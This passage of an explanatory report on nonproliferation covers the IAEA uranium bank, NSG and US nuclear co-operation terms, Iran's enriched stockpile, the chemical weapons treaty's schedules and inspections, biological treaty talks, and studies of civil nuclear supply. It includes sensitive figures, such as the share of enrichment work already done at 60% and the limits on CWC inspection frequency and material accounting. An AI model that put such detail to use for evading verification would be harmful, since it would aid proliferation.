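| 5%, the top of the usual range for reactor fuel | 43 | 78% |
| 20%, for some advanced reactors | 16 | 92% |
| 60% | 4 | 98% |

The last three rows assume that the plant stops stripping the waste once its U-235 content falls to that of natural uranium, so the waste can be reused as feed.

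In February 2004 President George W. Bush proposed that the main exporters guarantee reactor fuel, at a reasonable cost, to states that renounced enrichment and reprocessing. He also asked the NSG to refuse equipment for either process to any state that did not already have a full-scale, working plant. A few days earlier, the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan had confessed to selling centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

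Many governments nevertheless saw the offer as an attempt to take away a right. It divided states by what they already owned, regardless of their record of compliance. Brazil had an enrichment plant under construction, and Canada, Australia and South Africa had uranium they might one day want to enrich. The NPT had already divided states permanently, using a 1967 cutoff, and the offer would add a second division. A state that gave up enrichment would also depend on the good will of a few suppliers for as long as its reactors ran, perhaps 60 years, and the Tarapur case had shown that a supplier could cut off fuel.

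NSG members argued about the proposal for seven years, and in 2011 they adopted criteria based mainly on the buyer's conduct. A buyer of enrichment or reprocessing technology must belong to the NPT, comply fully with safeguards, and have both a full safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol in force. While the protocol is pending, suppliers can accept other arrangements approved by the IAEA's board, including a regional one, which suited Brazil and Argentina. Suppliers of enrichment plants should also try to keep the design and manufacturing know-how from the buyer (the "black box" approach). The guidelines are not legally binding.

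### The fuel bank in Kazakhstan

The idea of a fuel guarantee survived in a more modest form. In December 2010 the IAEA's board approved a bank of low-enriched uranium under the agency's control. No member voted against it, but six abstained, including Brazil, Argentina and South Africa. The bank opened in 2017 at the Ulba Metallurgical Plant in Oskemen, Kazakhstan, and French and Kazakh companies filled it in late 2019.

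The International Atomic Energy Agency's low-enriched uranium bank holds 90 tonnes of uranium hexafluoride enriched to up to 4.95%, about enough for the first full core of one large reactor. Voluntary contributions funded its entire $150 million budget, which covers buying the uranium and about 20 years of operation. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, gave $50 million, much of it from the investor Warren Buffett, and the US government gave almost as much. The European Union contributed up to €25 million, Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates $10 million each, Norway $5 million and Kazakhstan $400,000.

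A state can buy from the bank if it meets three conditions:

- An exceptional disruption has cut off fuel for one of its power stations, and it cannot get enriched uranium on the market, from another government or in any other way.
- The IAEA's latest safeguards report found no diversion of its declared nuclear material, and its board is not considering any safeguards problem there.
- It has a safeguards agreement in force that covers all its peaceful nuclear activities.

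The IAEA's Director General decides whether a state qualifies. The buyer pays the market price in advance, and the agency uses the money to replace the stock. The buyer must also promise not to enrich the uranium further or reprocess it without the agency's consent. The main difference from Bush's offer is that the buyer does not have to renounce enrichment. The board's decision expressly left each state's fuel-cycle rights intact.

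No state is known to have drawn on the bank, but that is weak evidence about its value, because insurance can be useful without paying out and the commercial market has supplied most reactor operators reliably. The bank could help one country, or perhaps a few for a short time, but not a region that lost its supplier. It stores uranium hexafluoride, which a factory must still turn into fuel assemblies designed for the reactor. If the only company able to make them belongs to the supplier that imposed the cut-off, the uranium alone won't keep the reactor running.

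Since 2010, Russia has kept a reserve of 120 tonnes of uranium at Angarsk, in Siberia, for release at the IAEA's request, and the United States has set aside a larger stock. Both reserves are held on the territory of a supplier that might be a party to the dispute. Kazakhstan was a more reassuring host for the IAEA's bank, but it is landlocked, so shipments still have to cross Russia or China. The IAEA signed transit agreements with both.

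### Unequal terms: the UAE, India and Saudi Arabia

American firms may export reactors and nuclear fuel only to countries that have a co-operation agreement under section 123 of the US Atomic Energy Act. The United States has 26 such agreements, covering 50 countries, according to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Two Senate Democrats push last-ditch effort to block Saudi nuclear deal* (2026). Each must require IAEA safeguards on the transferred material and, for most partners, give the United States a veto over reprocessing. Congress has 90 days to block a new agreement. An agreement in force permits trade but does not oblige any company to sell.

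The UAE accepted the strictest terms in its 2009 agreement with the United States. It made a binding promise not to enrich uranium or reprocess fuel on its territory, and it accepted the Additional Protocol. US officials began calling this combination the "gold standard", although American law doesn't require it. The agreement also lets the UAE ask to renegotiate if the United States gives better terms to another non-nuclear-weapon state in the Middle East. South Korea has since built four power reactors in the UAE.

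India had rejected the NPT, tested weapons again in 1998 and kept part of its programme closed to inspectors, so the 1992 rule barred NSG members from selling it reactors or fuel. On 6 September 2008 the NSG waived the rule for India alone. India had agreed to separate its civil and military facilities, place 14 of its 22 power reactors under safeguards, sign an Additional Protocol and continue its moratorium on testing. The Arms Control Association notes that critics consider India's protocol a weak version of the Model Additional Protocol. The United States then signed a co-operation agreement with India that promised to support an Indian fuel reserve for the lifetime of its reactors, a stronger assurance than most NPT members have.

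The waiver opened more Indian reactors to inspectors than 34 years of export denial had, but imported fuel for the civil reactors also left India free to use more of its scarce domestic uranium for weapons. Pakistan asked for the same treatment and didn't get it. It continued to buy reactors from China, which claimed that an agreement made before it joined the NSG in 2004 covered the sales.

Saudi Arabia belongs to the NPT, and the Arms Control Association finds no evidence that it has violated the treaty. But Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman said in 2018 that if Iran built a bomb, his country would follow as soon as possible. For more than a decade, talks with the United States stalled because the Saudis would accept neither the Additional Protocol nor a ban on enrichment. The Trump administration dropped both demands, and the two governments signed a 30-year agreement in July 2026.

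The agreement provides for a two-year joint study of enrichment. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD 2026), a hawkish Washington think tank, says the study could lead to enrichment of up to 5% on Saudi soil, and that a separate study would consider up to 20%. If a plant went ahead, the United States might build and run it as a black box, without giving Saudi Arabia access to the technology. Davenport (2026) points out in *Trump Adds Conditions to U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal* that no US co-operation agreement has ever led to the supply of enrichment technology. She also relays a Wall Street Journal report that Saudi Arabia could pursue enrichment alone or with another partner after ten years if the study went against it.

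In place of the Additional Protocol, a bilateral agreement gives IAEA inspectors access at 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already on site. The protocol has the same notice periods, but the agreement applies them only at sites where the two countries co-operate. It would therefore give inspectors little help in finding a secret plant elsewhere, the problem that led governments to write the protocol. The arrangement also conflicts with the NSG's 2011 criteria. Because the agreement needs the approval of the IAEA's board, Washington could argue that it is an acceptable substitute while a protocol is pending, but Saudi Arabia has not agreed to negotiate a protocol. The administration's proliferation assessment does not address this conflict.

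The administration argues that Saudi Arabia would otherwise buy from China or Russia, whose conditions are looser. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's Director General, has called the inspection terms satisfactory, according to WPXI's *Trump’s Saudi civilian nuclear deal faces a key Senate vote*. But the Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues that exempting Saudi Arabia will undermine the effort to make the protocol universal, and NTI expects other partners to seek similar terms. The UAE's agreement has a clause that provides for such a request.

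| | UAE | India | Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPT | Member | Never joined | Member |
| Enrichment | Renounced | Own plants, some for military use | Joint study, possible US-built plant |
| Inspections | All nuclear material, plus the Additional Protocol | Facilities India lists as civil, plus a narrower protocol | All nuclear material, plus extra access at sites of co-operation |
| Who granted the terms | United States | NSG by consensus, then the United States | United States, pending at the start of December 2026 |

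Compliance records do not explain these differences. The UAE had a clean record, yet it gave up the most. India received its waiver when Washington wanted it as a partner against China and American companies wanted its business. Commercial and strategic motives are just as visible in the Saudi deal.

The Saudi agreement was still not in force at the start of December 2026. The congressional review was due to end in mid-December, after which the two governments could bring the agreement into effect by exchanging diplomatic letters. Senators Jeff Merkley and Ed Markey planned to force a vote on a resolution to block it, but Republicans controlled both chambers and the president could veto the resolution. Trump had added another obstacle by insisting that Saudi Arabia first join the Abraham Accords, under which several Arab states recognised Israel. The agreement contains no such condition,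 according to AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026). Democrats won both chambers in November's elections and could still obstruct the agreement's implementation from January.

### Iran and the right to enrich

Iran insists on enriching its own uranium, partly because it does not trust others to supply it. In the 1970s it lent money to Eurodif, a French enrichment venture, and bought an indirect share in it, but the venture never delivered any enriched uranium to Iran. Iran is partly to blame, since its revolutionary government cancelled its nuclear contracts and later asked for deliveries. In August 2025 the deputy foreign minister, Majid Takht-Ravanchi, said that Iran could accept limits on enrichment but would never stop, because "we need to rely on ourselves, not on empty promises" (The Media Line, *IAEA Deputy Holds Talks in Tehran*). The United States was demanding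 a complete end to enrichment at the time.

Suppliers have their own reasons to distrust Iran, which hid its enrichment programme for years, until the disclosures of 2002 and 2003. In a 2015 deal, Iran accepted a 3.67% limit on enrichment, a cap on its uranium stockpile and the Additional Protocol in return for sanctions relief. Trump withdrew from the deal in 2018, although Iran was complying. Iran began to exceed the limits the next year, and in 2021 it suspended the protocol and started enriching to 60%. Iran had accepted closer inspection than almost any other state and still lost the promised benefits, which makes any later guarantee from Washington harder to believe.

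On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined on 22 June. Inspectors had been working in Iran almost daily before the attacks, but they have had no access to the bombed sites since. A second war began on 28 February 2026. Iran accuses the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for the attacks, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*.

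The IAEA does not know the location or condition of Iran's 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%. That stock contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities, and the table above shows that 98% of the enrichment work needed to make it weapons-grade is already done. The IAEA also does not know where another 8,599.6 kg of less enriched uranium is. In September 2026, its board referred Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in 20 years. On 13 November, the IAEA reported that it could not rule out that Iran had diverted declared material (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*), a finding that alone would make Iran ineligible for the fuel bank.

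Grossi told the Security Council in October that the IAEA had seen no repair work at any of Iran's bombed plants since June 2025, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026). This offers limited reassurance because the IAEA has no inspectors at those sites and enrichment could resume at a smaller, undeclared one.

Treaty members were due to debate these issues at the 2026 NPT Review Conference, scheduled for April and May in New York. Goodman, writing in March, expected Iran to press its complaint about the attacks of June 2025. He thought members could agree only on general language about attacks on nuclear facilities, without naming a culprit. The previous conference, in 2022, had failed because Russia blocked criticism of its seizure of Ukrainian nuclear facilities. Goodman considered the debate over the right to nuclear technology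 "both bitter and pointless", since states accept only wording that repeats the treaty, and he wanted delegates to concentrate on practical assistance.

Practical assistance would do little to resolve the dispute with Iran, which was no closer to settlement in November, when no talks on its nuclear programme were under way. Iran claimed then that it was still meeting its obligations but need not submit to full monitoring while the United States threatened to attack. Kommersant's *Парламент Ирана готов «в кратчайшие сроки» выйти из ДНЯО* reports that the chairman of the Iranian parliament's national security committee said members could quickly pass a law to leave the NPT if the leadership decided to. The treaty allows a state to withdraw on three months' notice if extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. Iran's safeguards agreement lasts only as long as its membership,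 so withdrawal would also end the inspectors' legal right to look for the missing uranium.

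## Chemical and biological treaties: control by substance, quantity and purpose

Nuclear suppliers can withhold enrichment plants because only a handful of states make them, but the ingredients of chemical weapons are ordinary goods that factories in nearly every country make, buy or use for plastics, pesticides, inks and medicines. Phosgene caused most of the gas deaths of the First World War, and industry now produces millions of tonnes of it a year to make foams and hard plastics. A government that tried to keep such chemicals from every state it distrusted would badly damage those states' civil industry, and many of them could make the chemicals themselves.

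The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) opened for signature in January 1993 and entered into force on 29 April 1997. It lets the chemicals circulate but forbids certain uses of them. No party may keep chemical weapons, whereas the NPT lets five states keep nuclear ones. Parties that had stockpiles had to destroy them under inspection, and the United States, the last party with a large stockpile, finished in July 2023. By 2024 the treaty had 193 parties. Its inspectors work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague.

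### A ban on purposes

OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention* defines a chemical weapon as any toxic chemical or precursor, unless it is intended for a permitted purpose and "the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". Permitted purposes include industry, farming, research, medicine, protection against chemical weapons, and law enforcement. A laboratory may hold a few grams of sarin to test gas masks, but five tonnes would count as a chemical weapon because the quantity alone is inconsistent with that purpose.

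A definition by purpose also covers chemicals that nobody has invented yet. When a Novichok nerve agent killed Dawn Sturgess in England in 2018, the treaty's lists did not yet include the Novichoks, but using one as a weapon was already illegal. The parties added three families of chemicals and one individual chemical to the lists in 2019, the first change since the treaty began, according to OPCW's *Declarations Handbook* (2022).

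Inspectors cannot observe an intention, however, so the treaty also needs lists to tell them where to look.

### The three schedules

The lists, called schedules, group chemicals by their danger and their civil use. Schedule 1 contains chemicals that armies have used as weapons, or easily could, and that have little or no other use. Schedule 2 chemicals pose a significant risk, and industry does not make them in large commercial quantities. Schedule 3 chemicals may also be weapons or precursors, but industry may need them in bulk. A fourth category covers factories that make large amounts of unlisted organic chemicals. The UK government (2016) tells firms that this category exists because such plants are versatile enough to make other things.

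| Category | Examples | Yearly amount that requires a declaration | Yearly amount that exposes a site to routine inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin, VX, mustard gas, ricin | Almost any production; laboratories making under 100 g for research or medicine are exempt | Every declared facility |
| Schedule 2, toxic chemicals | BZ; amiton and PFIB | 1 kg of BZ; 100 kg of the others | 10 kg of BZ; 1 tonne of the others |
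| Schedule 2, precursors | Thiodiglycol, also an ink solvent | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, hydrogen cyanide | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| Unlisted organic chemicals | Much of the chemical industry | 200 tonnes, or 30 tonnes if they contain phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 200 tonnes |

Schedule 1 also limits quantity. A country may hold no more than one tonne of these chemicals in total for permitted purposes, and may acquire no more than one tonne in a year, according to the rules reproduced by NACWC, India's national authority for the treaty. The other categories have no such limit. A company may make any amount of phosgene, provided that its government reports the production and allows inspections.

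### Phosgene from factory to border

A factory might make 50,000 tonnes of phosgene a year and turn all of it into an ingredient of polyurethane foam on the same site. The phosgene still counts as production, because the treaty defines production as forming a chemical through a reaction. A customer that only consumed phosgene would not have to declare its site, because the duty to declare sites for Schedule 3 chemicals such as phosgene applies to producers. For Schedule 2 chemicals, the duty also covers sites that process or consume them.

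The factory's government declares the site's name and address, the chemical and its purpose. Declarations of past production are due within 90 days of the end of each year, and declarations of planned production are due 60 days before the year starts. Under the treaty's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, the government gives the amount only as a range, here "10,000 to 100,000 tonnes". Other parties can ask for the list of sites and chemicals, but they do not receive the amounts. Small producers do not have to declare. In an example from the UK government's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2025), a company with three plants on one site making 10, 5 and 6 tonnes need not submit anything because the total is below 30 tonnes.

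At 50,000 tonnes, the factory is liable to inspection. The OPCW picks Schedule 3 sites at random, with weights for geography and for what it knows about each site. A site can receive at most two such visits a year, and the annex caps the number per country. For a country with N declared sites in the Schedule 3 and unlisted categories together:

maximum inspections per year = 3 + 0.05 × N, or 20 if that is lower

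A country with 40 sites can receive up to five inspections a year. One with 1,000 sites can receive up to 20, so the average site there would wait at least 50 years for a visit.

The government gets at least 120 hours' notice, and the visit lasts no more than 24 hours unless both sides agree to extend it. Inspectors check that the factory matches its declaration and, above all, that nobody is making Schedule 1 chemicals there. They may look at storage areas, feed lines, control equipment, waste systems and the outside of the reaction vessels. They can take samples, but they see company records only if the government agrees that the records would help.

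Unlike nuclear inspectors, chemical inspectors do not try to account for all the declared material. A declared range of 10,000 to 100,000 tonnes could conceal the diversion of thousands of tonnes. This approach is defensible because a state with a chemical industry could secretly make phosgene without touching the declared supply, and a civil plant making nerve agent would be more dangerous. But a clean inspection is only modest evidence about where the phosgene went. The EU's threshold for large AI models also relies on self-reported quantities, and Ansari finds no independent technical check on them, not even an occasional visit.

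Any party may request a challenge inspection at any site in another party's territory to settle suspicions that routine visits cannot. No government requested one in the treaty's first 25 years.

Little phosgene crosses borders because factories prefer to use the poisonous gas where they make it. If the company did export some to another party to the treaty, the treaty would require no certificate. Both governments would include the sale in their yearly totals for each trading partner, so the OPCW could compare the two figures. Belgium's Walloon region applies this reporting duty from 500 kg per product and country, and exempts mixtures with 30% or less of a Schedule 3 chemical, according to Economie Wallonie's *Schedule 3 products*. The comparison works only if both governments collect the data. OPCW (2024) counted 133 parties with full rules on reporting Schedule 3 transfers, about 69%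 of the membership, and another nine with partial rules.

### Trade as a reason to join

Sales to states outside the treaty follow stricter rules that vary by schedule. According to WTO's *International export regulations and control*, parties may transfer Schedule 1 chemicals only to one another, and only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes. Both governments must notify the OPCW at least 30 days before a transfer, and the recipient may not pass the chemicals on.

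The treaty let countries that had not joined buy Schedule 2 chemicals from parties for three years, until 29 April 2000, if their governments certified the end use. After that date, parties could no longer sell to them. The United States wrote this deadline into its export rules in May 1999 (vLex's *Export administration regulations* reprints the notice). Parties may not buy Schedule 2 chemicals from non-members either, so a country that stays out loses both suppliers and customers.

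Countries that have not joined the Chemical Weapons Convention can still buy Schedule 3 chemicals with an end-use certificate. A foam maker in Egypt, which has not joined, could buy phosgene from a member country if the Egyptian government certified that the buyer would use it only for permitted purposes and would not resell it. The certificate must also give the chemical's type, quantity and end use, and the end user's name and address. The US Export Administration Regulations' *Chemical Weapons Convention Requirements* (2009) requires a government document, so the buyer's own promise is not enough. The certificate does not replace a national export licence where one applies, according to eCFR, the US government's online code of regulations.

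These rules give members a trade advantage, which the NPT did not clearly do in 1970. A non-member state could read the conditions in advance, had three years to meet them, and could end the Schedule 2 ban by joining. The restrictions are also mildest for the chemicals with the largest civil use. When the OPCW's member states reviewed the Schedule 3 rules, as the treaty required by April 2002, they credited such measures with "promoting universal adherence" (OPCW).

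Membership of the Chemical Weapons Convention grew from 87 states at entry into force to 193, but nobody has separated the effect of the trade rules from the effects of diplomacy and revulsion at chemical weapons. Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan were still not members in 2024. The first three have military reasons for staying out, which lost chemical sales are unlikely to outweigh.

### Article XI and the Australia Group

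The Chemical Weapons Convention makes its parties a stronger promise of access than the NPT does, though neither treaty obliges anyone to sell. Article VI gives each party the right to make, acquire, transfer and use toxic chemicals for permitted purposes. Article XI repeats the NPT's undertaking to facilitate the "fullest possible exchange" and adds two duties. Parties must not maintain restrictions among themselves that are incompatible with the treaty and impede peaceful trade in chemicals, and they must review their existing trade rules to bring them into line with it.

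Many of the existing trade rules came from the Australia Group. Iraq had made the chemical weapons it used against Iran in the 1980s with precursors and equipment bought partly from Western companies, so in 1985 Australia brought exporting governments together to co-ordinate their licensing. The group now has 43 participants, including the European Union. It has no treaty and decides by consensus. Its lists go beyond the CWC's schedules to cover production equipment, pathogens, and chemicals such as sodium cyanide, which gold mines use. Members agree that if one of them has refused a licence, the others will consult it before approving essentially the same sale.

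In August 1992, as the treaty negotiations ended, Australia said on the members' behalf that they would review their controls as the convention took effect, aiming to remove them for parties in full compliance. The controls remain in place three decades after the convention entered into force.

Iran, Cuba, Pakistan and other developing states object that this creates a second test of compliance, which the treaty did not authorise and which they cannot appeal. They argue that if a party has given up chemical weapons, declared its industry and opened it to inspectors, and the OPCW has found no breach, a group of exporters should not refuse it a reactor vessel. Such a refusal, they say, is a restriction that Article XI prohibits. Iran has a particular grievance, since its soldiers and civilians were the victims of the trade that led to the group's founding.

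Members answer that Article XI bars only restrictions incompatible with the treaty, and that the treaty itself forbids them to assist "in any way" with making chemical weapons. To comply, an exporter has to know who the buyer is. The schedules do not define what is illegal, so checking only scheduled chemicals would miss much of what a weapons programme buys. Members also say they approve the great majority of applications.

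Syria's record supports their case, because its membership in the CWC, even with inspections, did not prove compliance. Syria joined in 2013 and declared a stockpile for destruction, yet investigators from the UN and the OPCW concluded that its government used sarin at Khan Shaykhun in April 2017. The members' reply is weaker on their 1992 commitment. They never set a test by which a party could show full compliance and be released from the controls, and they do not publish their refusals, so outsiders cannot check how much peaceful trade the controls stop. India, a long-standing critic of such groups, avoided the problem by joining this one in 2018.

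The OPCW has little power to withdraw access. Under the treaty, no state can lose its membership. In 2021 the parties suspended Syria's right to vote and hold office, but individual exporters still decided what to sell it. The FCDO's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council* welcomed the restoration of Syria's rights in October 2026, after the fall of the Assad government. It also accuses Russia of repeatedly using Novichok agents and of using toxic chemicals systematically in Ukraine. Russia denies using chemical weapons and remains a party to the treaty.

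### A biological promise without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) opened for signature in 1972 and entered into force in 1975. It was the first treaty to ban a whole class of weapons by purpose, an approach the CWC later adopted. Article X contains the familiar promise that parties will facilitate the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information for peaceful biology, and it gives them a right to take part in that exchange.

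The treaty has no inspectorate, schedules or declaration thresholds. Quantity thresholds like the CWC's would work badly for biological agents, because a small culture of bacteria can grow into a large one. A vaccine factory also uses much of the equipment that a weapons programme would need. Parties exchange yearly reports on their laboratories. A party that suspects another of a violation can complain to the Security Council, where the permanent members have a veto. The Soviet Union helped to draft the treaty and joined it, but secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history until the country's last years.

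In the 1990s, governments began negotiating a binding protocol that included declarations and visits. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose companies' secrets, and the talks collapsed. Since then the parties have argued about whether co-operation or verification should come first. Exporting states want confidence that a recipient's work is peaceful before they share sensitive technology. Many importing states reply that Article X already binds everyone, and that they should not accept inspections while exporters remain free to refuse them technology. Yet many developing states also want binding verification if it comes with enforceable co-operation, and Washington has resisted a binding arrangement.

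The current attempt began in 2022, when the parties set up a working group on seven subjects, including Article X, verification and scientific advice. The group operates by consensus. It did not finish in December 2025 and added a session in February 2026, according to CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025). By the end of its ninth session in August, delegates had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5% of a draft report, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). That figure overstates the progress, because any delegation can still reopen agreed passages if the whole report fails, and the unfinished passages include the hardest ones.

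The draft centres on two planned bodies, one to advise on science and one to arrange co-operation under Article X. Delegates reordered paragraphs so that the two decisions would mirror each other, a sign of how closely they link them politically. Importing states have already made a concession on funding. India recalled that the co-operation fund was originally to come from compulsory dues and would now rely on voluntary contributions. The United States then objected to accepting money from donors that are not parties, although the Netherlands warned that it would probably give nothing if the EU could not contribute.

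The delegates agreed on most of a list of verification topics for a further working group to discuss. They have not agreed to any inspections, and the United States questioned references to a "legally-binding" arrangement. India asked that any arrangement apply equally to all parties.

Export controls remain the most difficult subject. Importing states want a way to challenge refused licences, while exporting states want to keep the decision to themselves. The same dispute exists under the CWC. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) describes transfer controls as deeply contested. Delegates agreed a paragraph on restrictions in August, but only after rewriting it to refer back to what earlier conferences had accepted. One of its two sub-paragraphs stayed open. Iran and Russia have raised objections to the draft in recent sessions.

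The group's last scheduled session runs from 7 to 11 December 2026, according to UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention Working Group on the Strengthening of the Convention*, ahead of a review conference in 2027. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding". Some individual delegates have begun to ask whether a different forum might work better. Richard Guthrie, who writes the CBW Events reports, thinks the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which bans the use of biological weapons, would be an obvious choice. The Protocol has no equivalent of Article X, so importing states could not invoke a promise of exchange there.

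## Whether civil nuclear supply spread weapons

The nuclear, chemical and biological treaties all assume that states can trade in a dangerous technology for civil purposes without spreading the weapons. Nuclear history offers the best test of this assumption, because governments have signed thousands of civil nuclear agreements since the 1950s and historians know roughly which countries tried to build a bomb. Political scientists distinguish pursuing nuclear weapons, which means taking serious steps such as a cabinet-level decision, from acquiring them, which means testing or finishing one. The political scientist Christopher Way counts only seventeen countries that pursued them between 1954 and 2009, so reclassifying a single country can change a study's result.

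### Civil agreements and the countries that sign them

The statistical case against civil supply comes mainly from Matthew Fuhrmann. *Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann 2009) found that countries with more civil nuclear agreements with other governments were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons and to acquire them. He had collected more than 2,000 such agreements, signed between 1950 and 2000, for a companion article. The link held even for help that suppliers consider innocuous, such as training scientists or providing research and power reactors. Trained engineers and working reactors make a later weapons programme cheaper, so they may tempt a government that would not have started one from scratch. Fuhrmann concluded that "proliferation-proof" assistance does not exist and urged suppliers to reconsider giving any.

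Selection makes the effect of civil supply hard to isolate. A government that already wants a bomb has good reason to sign civil agreements, so its ambition may explain both the agreements and the weapons programme. Sweden, for instance, created its nuclear energy programme in the late 1940s explicitly to lay the foundation for a weapons programme. Suppliers' choices add another bias. In the companion article, *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side*, Fuhrmann (2009) found that governments give civil help mainly for strategic reasons and pay little attention to nonproliferation norms. If suppliers favour their allies and their enemies' enemies, they end up helping countries that have enemies, which are the most likely to want a bomb anyway. Researchers can adjust for wars and rivalries, but they have no yearly measure of governments' secret intentions.

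Four critics challenged the article the following year, and the journal published Fuhrmann's reply with their letters (Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues (2010), in *Correspondence*). One critic, Matthew Kroenig, had just published results on reactors that conflicted with Fuhrmann's.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as civil help. Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, objects that many agreements on nuclear power never produced a power station. He lists 24 countries in Fuhrmann's data that signed such an agreement but had not begun building a power reactor by 2003. Five of them (Australia, Egypt, Iraq, Libya and Syria) also pursued nuclear weapons. Fuhrmann's method can count these five as countries that received civil help and then sought nuclear weapons, depending on when they signed, while Miller's counts them as countries that sought weapons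 without a nuclear energy programme. Both could be right, because signing agreements may be associated with an interest in weapons even if building power stations is not.

### Enrichment, reprocessing and bomb designs

Kroenig (2009), in *Importing the Bomb*, looked at a much narrower kind of help. He defined "sensitive" assistance as help with building an enrichment or reprocessing plant, a significant quantity of weapons-grade material, or help with designing and building the bomb itself. Such help lets a country copy a proven design and learn from engineers who have already made the mistakes. It can also present other governments with a finished plant before they have organised any pressure. Kroenig found twelve recipients:

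| Recipient | First help | Supplier | Bomb design included? | First nuclear weapon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 1958 | Soviet Union | No | 1964 |
| Israel | 1959 | France | Yes | 1967 |
| Japan | 1971 | France | No | None |
| Pakistan | 1974 | France, then China | Yes | 1990 |
| Taiwan | 1975 | France | No | None |
| Iraq | 1976 | Italy | No | None |
| Brazil | 1979 | West Germany | No | None |
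| Egypt | 1980 | France | No | None |
| Iran | 1984 | China, Pakistan | Suspected | None |
| Algeria | 1986 | China | No | None |
| Libya | 1997 | Pakistan | Yes | None |
| North Korea | 1997 | Pakistan | Suspected | 2006, after the study period |

His data cover 156 countries from 1945 to 2000. Nine acquired nuclear weapons, three of which had received sensitive help. He used a hazard model, which estimates how much a given factor changes a country's risk of acquiring the bomb at any point, and adjusted for income, industry, rivals, allies, type of government and trade. Sensitive help multiplied the risk by about eight. The standard error implies a 95% range of roughly 2 to 28 times. Among the 18 countries that already had a weapons programme, sensitive help multiplied the risk by a little over four.

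To deal with selection, Kroenig also matched each observation of a recipient with one of a similar country that had received nothing. The estimate rose to nearly thirteen times. But matching only removes differences recorded in the data, which don't include a hidden wish for the bomb.

The result depends on China, Israel and Pakistan. The effect remained when Kroenig dropped any one of them, but it was no longer statistically significant when he dropped any two. Those three are also poor guides to the risk of a civil sale. Israel and Pakistan received bomb designs along with their plants, and Moscow helped China partly to strengthen its ally's defences against the United States. Japan took French reprocessing technology for a civil programme and has not built a bomb. The estimate of eight combines military help with civil sales, so it gives no separate figure for a civil enrichment plant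 under inspection, which is what most importing states say they want.

In a footnote, Kroenig also tested whether ordinary reactor help spread weapons. Countries that had received foreign help building a research or power reactor were, if anything, less likely to acquire nuclear weapons. The estimate was negative in every model and statistically significant in some. He suggested that the Non-Proliferation Treaty might be working as intended, with states giving up the weapons option in return for civil help. But the same pattern could appear if suppliers preferred to sell reactors to countries they trusted.

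Kroenig admits that the line between sensitive and ordinary help is also often fuzzy in practice. He does not list India as a recipient of sensitive help, although the plutonium for its 1974 explosion came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied. A reactor can matter a great deal to a country that can build its own reprocessing plant.

Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow studied a third channel, the IAEA's own technical assistance. Their 2014 article, as Miller summarises it, links the agency's aid on the nuclear fuel cycle to a higher chance of proliferation. The finding is awkward for the IAEA, which has to keep its help out of military programmes, but the same doubt about cause applies. Members request the projects they want, and a government planning to make its own fissile material would be especially likely to request fuel-cycle training. The aid could have advanced such a programme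 or simply been an early sign of one.

### Power reactors

Miller asked whether countries with nuclear power stations were more likely to start weapons programmes. Between 1945 and 2009, 28 countries built, started building or inherited power reactors and never pursued nuclear weapons. They include several in dangerous positions, such as Japan, Finland and both Germanys. Of the countries that did pursue nuclear weapons, only Argentina had a power reactor running when its programme began, and historians dispute whether Argentina ever meant to build a weapon.

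For each country in each year from 1954 to 2000, Miller recorded whether it had a power reactor and whether it began a weapons programme the following year. His percentages correspond to these counts:

| | Weapons programmes begun | Country-years observed | Yearly chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power reactor running | 1 | 592 | 0.17% |
| No power reactor running | 14 | 5,606 | 0.25% |
| Reactor running or under construction | 4 | 780 | 0.51% |
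| Neither | 11 | 5,418 | 0.20% |

Countries with nuclear energy programmes pursued weapons either more or less often than other countries, depending on whether unfinished reactors count. Richer and more industrial countries are more likely both to build reactors and to be able to make bombs, so Miller ran nine regressions with different measures and controls. Seven gave a negative estimate, and none was statistically distinguishable from zero. On the broadest measure, after adjusting for wealth and industry, a nuclear energy programme raised the odds of pursuing weapons by 40%, while industrial capacity raised them sevenfold.

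Miller acknowledges that his study has low statistical power: with one to four relevant events, it could easily miss a real effect. His data rule out the old fear that power stations routinely lead to bombs, but not a modest increase in risk.

Miller then compared countries that were already pursuing weapons. Four of the nine with an energy programme succeeded, against three of the eight without one. Moving North Korea from the second group to the first changes the success rates from about 44% and 38% to 50% and about 29%. Miller has decent reasons for leaving it where it is, including satellite images that showed no power lines at its reactors, but the comparison is sensitive to this one classification.

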